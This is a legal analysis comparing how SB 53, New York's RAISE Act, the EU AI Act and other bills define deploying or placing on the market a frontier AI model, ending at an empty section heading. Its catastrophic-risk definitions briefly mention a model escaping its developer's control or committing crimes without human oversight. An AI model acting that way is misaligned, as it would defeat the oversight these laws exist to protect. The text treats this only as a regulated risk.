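# What counts as deploying an AI model: the definitions in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act compared with developers' own safety frameworks

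## The three laws, the company frameworks, and why the moment of deployment matters

Deployment is the step at which a developer puts an AI model to use or lets other people use it. Laws on the most capable models tie some of their duties to that step. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) use the verb "deploy". The European Union's AI Act uses "placing on the market" in its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers have also published safety frameworks, in which they promise certain tests and safeguards before "deployment", but they often mean something else by the word. So a developer may have deployed a model under one text but not under another on the same day.

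### One model, from training to published weights

Suppose a company begins training a new language model in January. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and for a leading model this occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. California's law already covers the company, even though nobody can use the model yet. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a large enough model or "initiated the training" of one.

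By April the model works, and the company's engineers start using it to write code and run experiments. This internal use can go on for months before any customer sees the model. It carries its own risks, since the model may be working inside the systems that hold the company's code and its other models. One of these risks, named in SB 53, is that a model might get around the mechanisms meant to oversee it.

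In May the company gives access to outside testers, perhaps a government institute or a firm with expertise in biological weapons, to probe for dangerous abilities. In June it makes a limited release to a few dozen chosen customers under a label such as "preview" or "trusted access". This stage is the hardest to classify, because those customers use the model for their own work and also report back on how it performs. General release comes in July, when anyone who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model through an app or an API. The weights stay on the company's servers, so it can still change or withdraw the model.

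Some developers publish a model's weights for download. Anyone with a copy can then run the model, alter it and pass it on, and the developer can't recall those copies.

Real releases don't always follow this order. Internal use continues after general release, testers may work alongside preview customers, and a developer who publishes weights may skip the preview. An engineer could fairly say the company deployed this model in April, a salesperson could say June, and a newspaper could say July.

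### What a legal trigger does

A legal trigger is the event that brings a duty into force. Under SB 53, for example, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer, meaning one with enough revenue to fall into the law's upper tier, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already tend to publish with a new model. It may redact trade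 secrets or security details, but must then describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

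For the imaginary model, the report is due in June if the June preview counts as deploying. If only general release counts, it is due in July, and outside companies use the model for a month without a public report. If the company only ever lets its own staff use the model, the report is never due.

Much of this duty's value comes from its timing, because nobody has to approve the report. The developer can publish it and open access to the model at the same time, whatever the assessments found. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the state as choosing transparency and disclosure over control or limits on capability. The trigger means the information must be public by the time outsiders can use the model.

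Other duties in the same statute can apply before a model is deployed. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, whatever stage the model has reached, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Under the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a version of the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without having on file a current disclosure statement that lists its names, offices, main owners and contacts. A developer that trains a model in New York would need that statement on file in the January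 of the example, long before any customer uses the model.

In the EU, the date a provider places a model on the market can move its compliance deadline by two years. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a provider that placed a model on the market after 2 August 2025 had to comply from then on, while providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027.

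### Who the laws cover and who enforces them

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations | Over 10^26 training operations, with some link to New York | All general-purpose models; extra duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the upper tier | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $500 million in the previous year | None |
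| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

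An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, and 10^26 of them is a hundred million billion billion. Both states count the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU presumes systemic risk starting at a tenth of that figure, though a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the classification. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore meets the EU threshold but not the one in California and New York. The state definitions of "deploy" don't apply to models below the state threshold, however dangerous they may be.

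The revenue test splits developers of frontier models into two tiers. It includes affiliates' gross revenue, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporate group falls in the upper tier. A start-up with $80 million in revenue that trains a model above the threshold must publish the basic transparency report and report incidents, but it needn't publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments. The civil penalty in SB 53 applies only to "a large frontier developer" that breaks the rules, and the New York clause has the same limit, so these statutes don't fine smaller developers that fail to meet their duties.

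California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The list does not include "deploy", so the yearly review could lead to new thresholds for models and developers without changing what counts as deployment.

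New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's SB 53, including its definition of "deploy". The legislature passed a first version in 2025 and rewrote it in March 2026. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rewrite replaced a test based on computing power with a revenue test, cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and moved the start to January 2027. But New York allows only 72 hours for an incident report, compared with California's 15 days. It also exempts accredited colleges doing academic research and covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It requires large developers to renew the disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the programme's costs, and a missing statement costs $1,000 a day. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE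 Act does not protect employees who report dangers.

The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For the first year after the European duties took effect, the Commission could only work with providers informally. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers, evaluate their models and restrict access to them. It may not be able to use those powers at any scale. Days before they took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

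### Changes in Brussels and Washington

Two political efforts could have changed these dates, but so far neither has. One is the EU's "digital omnibus" on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It passed the European Parliament in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* says the package delays some compliance requirements, reduces the burden on smaller organisations and extends the ban on harmful uses. The new ban covers AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page dates it to December 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels has only bought itself time.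 Her criticism concerns high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, not general-purpose models. The rules for general-purpose models kept to their timetable, and Euronews published *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) on 2 August, after the omnibus had passed.

In the United States, the threat to the state laws is federal preemption, the principle that a valid federal law displaces a conflicting state one. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) describes two failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and a similar attempt in the annual defence bill also failed. President Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025, under which the Justice Department set up a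 task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). SB 53 had taken effect eight days earlier, on 1 January, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump’s Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. An order of this kind can't cancel a state law by itself, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains, so the administration has to argue in court from constitutional theories that are fragile or untested.

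A statute could do what the order can't, and there are now serious drafts. In July 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced a bill to create a national framework for developing and deploying advanced AI. Developers would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The sponsors had narrowed the bill's preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments, according to a release on Capitol Releases. A Senate draft goes further. It would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to stop a release, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Neither had become law by early December 2026. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, the House bill's co-sponsor, published a summary of an updated version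 but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

### What a safety framework is

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. Companies wrote the first ones voluntarily. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Frameworks usually set capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and the company tests each new model against them. If a model reaches a threshold, the company promises to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, before taking a further step, which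 is very often "deployment".

California's legislators started from this practice. They found in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers report consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires every large frontier developer to write, publish, carry out and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments when it decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". The company, not the state, sets the thresholds, and it can be fined up to a million dollars for failing to comply with its own framework.

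New York's list is the same, except that the Assembly's text requires a description "in detail". In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, send the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model, a Model Report on its systemic risks. Companies that don't sign have to report how else they intend to comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that published frameworks are the core of frontier regulation, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois, California and New York among the states that have enacted laws on these frameworks.

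So a company's own terms are now part of a legal duty. The statutes and frameworks can be compared on two points. The first is who must receive a model before it counts as deployed: the company's own staff, an outside tester, a chosen customer, or anyone at all. The second is what the developer must do once the model counts as deployed, and by when.

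## The California and New York definition of deploy

In California and New York, a developer has deployed a frontier model as soon as one outsider can use it, unless the developer gave access mainly to build or test the model. Section 22757.11(e) of SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to "a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with "other software". The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York has the same definition, word for word, in section 1420(5) of the General Business Law, which Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* reproduces as of November 2026.

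### Making a model available

A company deploys a model when it opens access to it, even if no one uses the model. If the company switches on its API at midnight and the first request arrives at 8 a.m., it deployed the model at midnight. The company can deploy a model while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Making a model available for any one of the four purposes counts as deploying it. People who type into a chat app use the model. Customers who reach it through an API can also combine it with their own software. Those who buy a fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on their data, can modify it without holding a copy. Someone who downloads published weights can use, modify and copy the model, and combine it with other software.

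A person who only receives a model's output cannot use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. If a company runs an unreleased model on its own machines and sells the translations it produces, the company hasn't made the model available to its customers. If the company's staff send an agent to work on other people's websites, the site owners have to deal with the model, but the company hasn't made it available to them either. A support chatbot on the company's website is different, because visitors who type questions into it are using the model, just as users of any chat app do.

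The definition does not require payment, so a free trial counts as much as a paid licence. It also does not require a minimum number of users or public access. Because "a third party" is singular, a developer that privately lets one bank use a new model must publish a transparency report on its website.

The definition doesn't mention a place either. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that SB 53 isn't limited to developers based in California, and Governor Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. Read literally, the definition means that a developer who opens a model only to one firm in Singapore has deployed it under California law. Whether California could enforce the duty against a company with no connection to the state is a constitutional question, but it has limited practical importance while so many of the companies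 concerned have their headquarters there.

The wording also doesn't specify who must make the model available. A start-up that builds a legal research app on somebody else's model gives third parties the use of that model, so under the literal wording it deploys it. The start-up owes no report, because that duty falls only on frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's account of the New York rewrite, confirms that companies that merely use, host, license or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. The company that trained the model can't wait for the app's launch to report, because it deployed the model when it gave the start-up access.

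Theft of a model's weights is probably not deployment, because the developer didn't make them available. Both states instead cover stolen weights under their rules on critical safety incidents, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

### Who is a third party

Neither statute defines "third party". A paying customer with no other tie to the developer almost certainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether recipients with much closer ties do.

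It is unclear whether a laboratory deploys a new model when it hands it to a sister company in the same corporate group, whose staff use it to plan advertising. Both statutes define "affiliate", roughly as a company under the same control, but outside that definition they use the word only to add up the group's revenue for the $500 million test. This suggests that the drafters treated a group as one unit only for revenue, and that the sister company is otherwise a third party. On the other hand, most people would call the handover internal, and a duty to publish a report whenever one subsidiary lends a model to another would depend on the group's legal structure rather than on any risk. Given this uncertainty, a group that wants to be safe would publish. The argument for treating the sister company as a third party is somewhat stronger in California, because section 5(b) of the act requires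 courts to construe it liberally, in line with its purposes, and the main purpose is transparency. The New York State Assembly's text has no such instruction.

A contractor who labels training data or looks for flaws in the model falls under the exclusion for development and evaluation, so it doesn't matter whether she is a third party. It is less clear whether an outside accountant who does the developer's books with its unreleased model is a third party. Under ordinary agency principles, someone who acts for a company on its instructions counts as the company, so this is internal use. If she also uses the model for her firm's other clients, the firm is a third party on any reading.

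The legislative history of SB 53 is little help on contractors. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's September 2025 hearing, lists removing contractors from the whistleblower protections among the late amendments. So lawmakers distinguished contractors from employees, but not to define deployment. Because of the amendment, a contractor who works with an undeployed model and reports something alarming could have no protection under the new chapter.

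Developers often keep their weights on a cloud company's servers. This probably isn't deployment, even though the cloud company physically holds the model and its machines constantly copy it, and "copying" is one of the four purposes. The host copies the weights on the developer's instructions and has no right to run the model for itself. The definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading. It covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and listing storage separately would be odd if storing a model on rented servers already deployed it. Many cloud companies also sell their customers access to other companies' models. If the host sells access to the developer's model, the developer has deployed it, at the latest when the host's customers can reach it.

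A government agency is also a third party under the definition's wording. A developer might argue otherwise because New York's definition of "person" excludes governmental bodies, but the definition of deploy doesn't use that word. The exclusion instead affects who counts as a developer, so a public laboratory that trained its own frontier model wouldn't be a frontier developer in New York.

Whether a developer deploys a model by giving it to an agency depends more on how the agency uses the model than on what kind of agency it is. The exclusion for evaluation applies if the agency tests the model for dangerous abilities, but the developer has deployed the model if agency staff use it to draft memos. SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Few contracts should conflict with it that directly, because the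 transparency report doesn't have to name customers. The clearest conflict would come from a contract that forbade the developer to reveal that the model exists. The Assembly's text has no equivalent clause.

### Access for developing or evaluating

The exclusion lets a developer bring in outside help before release without publishing anything. It covers, for example, a biosecurity firm that tests the model for weapons knowledge, or a training data supplier that needs to see the model's errors. But the developer must give the access for the "primary" purpose of developing or evaluating the model, and neither statute defines "primary". Neither sets a minimum share of use that must be testing, or a date after which a long test becomes ordinary use.

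It isn't certain whose purpose counts. Grammatically, the purpose belongs to the act of making the model available, which is the developer's act. On this reading, a developer who sincerely opens access for testing hasn't deployed the model, even if some testers also use it for other things. But how recipients use the model is still good evidence of what the developer intended. If two hundred companies run their daily business on a model for three months and file six bug reports in total, the developer will struggle to show that testing was the main purpose.

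This largely settles the case of a customer whose feedback improves the model. A customer who came to get work done has the model for use, even if the developer also trains on the feedback. Both statutes count later reinforcement learning as training, so a developer could argue that it is still developing the model with the customer's help. But by that argument, any chatbot whose developer learns from its conversations would count as still in development for as long as the company liked, and no report would ever be due. The difficult cases are contracts that oblige the customer to test the model and report back but also let it use the results commercially. Lawyers will have to weigh those two purposes against each other without guidance from the statutes.

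Giving a third party access for "modification" counts as deployment, but giving it access for "developing" the model does not, and an outside company that fine-tunes a model is doing both. A sensible reading would exclude work on the developer's model for the developer, such as a specialist firm improving its medical answers before launch, but count work on a customer's own version for the customer as deployment. The exclusion covers developing "the frontier model", and a customer's private variant isn't quite that.

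Because of the same words, "the frontier model", another practice that looks like testing can count as deployment. Suppose a developer lends model A to an outside evaluator to grade model B's answers in a safety evaluation. Because the evaluator isn't evaluating A, the developer has deployed it unless the loan is exempt for some other reason. New York's 2025 wording expressly exempted this situation, but the replacement dropped that exception.

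### Using a model and deploying it

A developer's own use of a model isn't deployment in either state, because the definition requires a third party. The rest of both statutes fits that reading. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" and "deployment" separately, which is decent but not conclusive evidence, since drafters often use overlapping words to be safe. The rule on safety frameworks is better evidence. It includes the phrase "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and the second half would be redundant if internal use were already deployment. The form for reporting a critical safety incident also has a separate entry for whether the incident involved internal use.

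The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the expert panel that Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier bill, used the phrase "internal deployment" in its June 2025 report, in a passage that the Assembly committee's analysis quotes. The panel thought that rules on such use were common for risky new technologies. Lawmakers took up the concern, but SB 53's definition of "deploy" excludes internal use, which the law covers under a different term and with a separate, weaker duty.

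The duty is weaker mainly because it is confidential. According to the committee's analysis, a late amendment removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures and sent summaries to the Office of Emergency Services instead. SB 53 exempts those summaries from public records requests. Gluck's chart is wrong, or at least confusing, in describing the transparency report as requiring publication of assessments about internal use.

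The committee's staff wrote that "the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment" but that transparency reports cover only models that a developer has released. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, similarly describes the law as focused on deployment-stage obligations. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to have safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down completely in place before training began.

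### The undefined release date

The transparency report must state the model's "release date", but neither statute defines "release". If a dozen customers get a model in June and everyone else gets it in July, the release date could be in either month.

Other evidence conflicts on whether "release" means deployment. Large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights". The weights of a model behind an API stay unreleased in that sense even after millions of people have used it, so release can't always mean deployment. But the committee's analysis of SB 53 treats the words as interchangeable, describing the duty as a transparency report "for each released model". If release means deployment, the developer only has to report the day it opened access. If it means general release, a developer that opens access in June and plans a general release in July has to put the July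 date in its June report, and that date may slip. The obvious solution is to give both dates and label them.

The report must also list any "generally applicable" restrictions on use, which leaves a similar gap because a special condition in one customer's contract needn't appear. A rule that only vetted security firms may have the model applies to everyone, so it probably belongs on the list, and a reader could then tell from the report that the release was limited.

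These requirements are not demanding, and a developer below the revenue threshold could meet them on a single web page. Gluck notes that the states differ slightly here, since California's law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures and New York's law omits that encouragement.

### What New York adds

New York copied California's definition of deploy, but section 1425 of the Assembly's text limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. California's act has no such limit. A developer that trains a model in Texas, runs its servers in Oregon and opens the model to one customer in Ohio has deployed it under both states' definition, but the RAISE Act doesn't apply to the model.

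The RAISE Act's terms "developed" and "operating" also cover models that nobody has deployed. A company that trains a model in New York has developed it there, even if it never shows the model to anyone. The law doesn't define "operating", but the word has to mean something besides developing and deploying, and it most naturally means running the model, including for the company's own purposes. A single engineer using an unreleased model from an office in Manhattan might be enough for the model to be operating "in part" in New York, and so might a server in Buffalo that answers requests from other states. Davis Wright Tremaine's narrower summary describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which leaves out developing and operating.

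The difference matters most for the disclosure statement, which a large developer may have to file from the first day of training. A privately held company must list everyone who holds five percent or more of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of fifty percent or more, and most will have none. The developer must renew the statement early if the model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially. The state publishes the list of developers that have filed.

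None of this involves assessing the model. The statement is useful because it lets New York learn which companies are working on frontier models before they have a product to announce, which the transparency report can't do.

The penalty clause for missing statements contains a drafting error. It applies to any person who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the law doesn't define. Read with the duty to provide a statement, the term must mean a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer. Otherwise, a small business in New York that operates somebody else's model would owe $1,000 a day.

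New York can clarify such points more easily than California. The new office in its Department of Financial Services can adopt rules to implement the act. Those rules could explain when a model is operating in the state, but they couldn't change the statutory definition of deploy. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in mid-November that the office had opened registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and that the Attorney General had set up a unit to enforce the law.

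### The definition New York repealed

The RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which included the developer's own use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one "foreseeably available to one or more third parties".

The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. A company could build and test a model for as long as it needed without deploying it, but using the model for anything else, such as work on the company's billing software, counted as deployment. The exception for evaluating extended to "other frontier models", but the exception for developing covered only the model itself. On the plain wording, an engineer who used this year's model to write the training code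 for next year's was therefore deploying this year's model. A company that relies on its newest model to build the next one would have deployed each model very early.

A good deal hung on that moment. Before deploying, a large developer had to:

- put a written safety and security protocol into effect, publish a redacted copy, and send that copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division;
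- record its tests and their results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
- implement safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model's own criminal conduct.

If the unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not deploy the model. Because deploying included using, the ban covered internal use of a dangerous model as well as its release, with the same exceptions for development and testing. Neither state has a similar ban now.

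The 2025 version also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whereas the replacement requires a basic transparency report from every frontier developer. But the 2025 version covered some distilled models, which a developer trains on the output of a larger model, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million. The replacement has no special rule for distilled models, so it covers them only if they pass 10^26 operations.

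Governor Hochul's stated objection was that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. That doesn't single out the definition of deploy, and New York may have dropped the wider wording simply because it adopted California's text wholesale. There is still a reasonable argument for the change. The day a company opens an API is easy to identify and visible from outside, unlike the day its engineers stop testing a model and start using it. A penalty of up to $10 million for getting the second date wrong would have been harsh. But New York could have kept the ban and given internal use a clearer trigger. Dropping the ban altogether was a much bigger loss than narrowing the definition.

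The wider wording may have been law for eight days, from 19 to 27 March 2026. It was due to take effect ninety days after the governor signed it. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, dates that signature to 19 December 2025 and the signature on the replacement to 27 March 2026.

### Illinois and the federal bills

Other legislatures have mostly borrowed California's wording, with one clear exception in the United States Senate.

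| Text | What counts as deploying | Developer's own use | Outside access that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53; RAISE Act as replaced in 2026 | Making the model available to a third party | Not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Using the model, or making it foreseeably available to a third party | Deployment, unless for development, evaluation or legal compliance | For training, developing or evaluating the model, evaluating other frontier models, or legal compliance |
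| Illinois SB 315 | Making the model available to a third party | Not deployment | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating the model |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Releasing, selling or giving access outside the developer's custody | Not deployment | None |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026 text) | Making the model available to a third party in interstate or foreign commerce | Not deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model |

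Illinois adds "researching" to California's exceptions for developing and evaluating a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does not count access as deployment if its primary purpose is "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. An earlier Illinois bill, *HB4799*, had only California's two verbs. The addition helps academics who study how a model works or behaves but don't develop it or evaluate it for anyone. In California they would have to argue that their work is a kind of evaluation, and often it will be. The research must be into the model itself, so if a chemist gets early access to speed up her work on batteries, the developer has deployed the model to her in both states. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It also requires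 the risk summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable. Like New York, it requires a disclosure statement before a large developer develops, deploys or operates a model in the state, but Illinois requires yearly renewal.

The exception is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal. It says a developer deploys a system when it acts to "release, sell, or otherwise provide access" to it "outside the custody of the developer", and it expressly includes publishing an open-source system. The bill has no exclusion for evaluation, so a developer that sends its weights to an outside testing firm has deployed the system. If the testing happens on the developer's premises, the system is arguably still in the developer's custody. The custody test is less clear for an API, which gives customers access while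 the weights stay with the developer. The words "provide access" suggest that this counts, and a bill about public release would make little sense if it missed most commercial releases. Storing weights with a cloud host is a harder case here than in California, because it looks like a transfer of custody even though the host has no permission to use them.

This bill would also put stricter conditions on deployment. A developer could not deploy a system unless it took part in a Department of Energy testing programme and handed over code, training data and weights on request, with a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superhuman AI, welcomed the bill but criticised it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal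 use. This gap exists partly because the bill's definition of deployment excludes systems that stay in the developer's custody. However, developers would have to take part in the programme even if they had only begun training, so the government could request material earlier than the commentary implies, though it would not receive any automatically.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, uses the California definition, including its exclusion, and adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce". That phrase ties the bill to Congress's constitutional power over commerce and would rarely change whether a model offered online counts as deployed.

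## Placing on the market in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not define deployment. Its definition of an AI system mentions systems that adapt "after deployment", but the duties for general-purpose models depend on when the developer places the model on the market. A comparison with California and New York therefore has to start from that phrase and the definitions it relies on.

### Four definitions

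Under Article 3(9), a company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the market when it first makes it available on the EU market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the system or model for distribution or use on that market as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A system is a model plus the parts people need to use it, such as a user interface, according to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. For example, a chatbot is a system built around a language model.

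Article 3(11) defines "putting into service", which applies only to systems. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system directly to a user for first use, or starts using it itself in the Union, for the system's intended purpose.

The Act's definition of "deployer" is likely to mislead American readers. Under Article 3(4), a deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. A hospital that uses an AI system to read scans is therefore a deployer, although a Californian lawyer would say that the company that released the system had deployed the model to the hospital. The Act calls that company a "provider", meaning someone who develops a system or model, or has one developed, and releases it under their own name. The company can also be a deployer, but only if it uses a system itself.

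Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. For models, it covers only "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The next two clauses of Article 2(1) extend the Act to users established in the Union and to foreign companies whose output is used there, but they mention only systems. Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a developer's purely internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market.

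### Terms from product law

The legislators took these terms from EU product law, which covers goods such as toys, lifts and pressure cookers. The Commission explains them in its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), cited as C(2025) 7719, follow the Blue Guide's interpretation of "placing on the market". The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

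Under the Blue Guide, supplying a product requires an offer or agreement between at least two people to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in the finished product. Sales, hires, loans and gifts all qualify, and no physical handover is needed. API access easily meets this requirement. A contract that a customer signs while a model is still in training doesn't place the model on the market, because the model isn't finished.

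The Blue Guide is less clear about the exact day a product is placed on the market. It treats an advertising campaign for existing products as a form of supply, but when a European buys goods online from a seller abroad, it treats them as placed on the market only when the seller confirms the order. If a developer advertises a finished model on 1 June and opens access on 15 June, the first passage points to 1 June and the second to the day the first order is confirmed. The Commission's examples for models all involve access, so 15 June seems the better answer, though a cautious developer would have its documents ready by 1 June.

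A product is placed on the Union market only once, when it is first made available anywhere in the Union. If a developer's first EU customer is in Malta, the developer has placed the model on the market for Germany and France as well, and supplying each later customer is a further "making available".

The Blue Guide applies this rule to each item, not to the type. When new safety rules for kettles come in, every kettle the manufacturer supplies afterwards must comply, even if the design is years old. This approach doesn't suit a model on a server well, because the model has no separate items. If each new customer's access counted as a new item, a model from 2024 would have had to comply as soon as it gained a customer after 2 August 2025, and the extra two years the Act gives to older models would have almost no effect. The Commission's guidelines avoid this by treating the model as a single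 product with a single date.

Under the Blue Guide, an online seller supplies the Union market if it directs its business at a member state, judging by where it delivers, which languages it uses and how customers can pay. A website that Europeans can merely open is not enough. An American developer whose sign-up page lists European countries and takes European cards is clearly supplying the Union market. One that refuses European sign-ups probably isn't, even if some users in Europe get in by disguising their location. Making a product in Europe for export does not place it on the market either, so a Paris laboratory that supplies its model only to customers in Brazil has no duties under the Act's rules for models. New York's RAISE Act would cover a New York laboratory that did the same, because it applies to models developed in the state.

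**Commercial activity.** A commercial activity is one carried out in a business context, whether or not the supplier charges. Non-profit organisations can act commercially too. Under the Blue Guide, the answer depends case by case on how regularly the supplier supplies products, what the product is and what the supplier intends. Charities and hobbyists who supply something occasionally are usually left out. A British government guide to EU product safety law, *EU Regulation 2023/988 on General Product Safety*, lists the same factors and applies them to digital products. So a company that gives away its model's weights is acting commercially, while a doctoral student who uploads one model probably isn't. A university group that releases models every few months could be judged commercial or non-commercial.

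This matters because the Act covers more than the largest models, which no hobbyist can afford to train. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in California and New York. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the draft guidelines had set the figure ten times lower. The Commission raised it partly because several of its examples below 10^23 were models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research.

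### The Commission's examples

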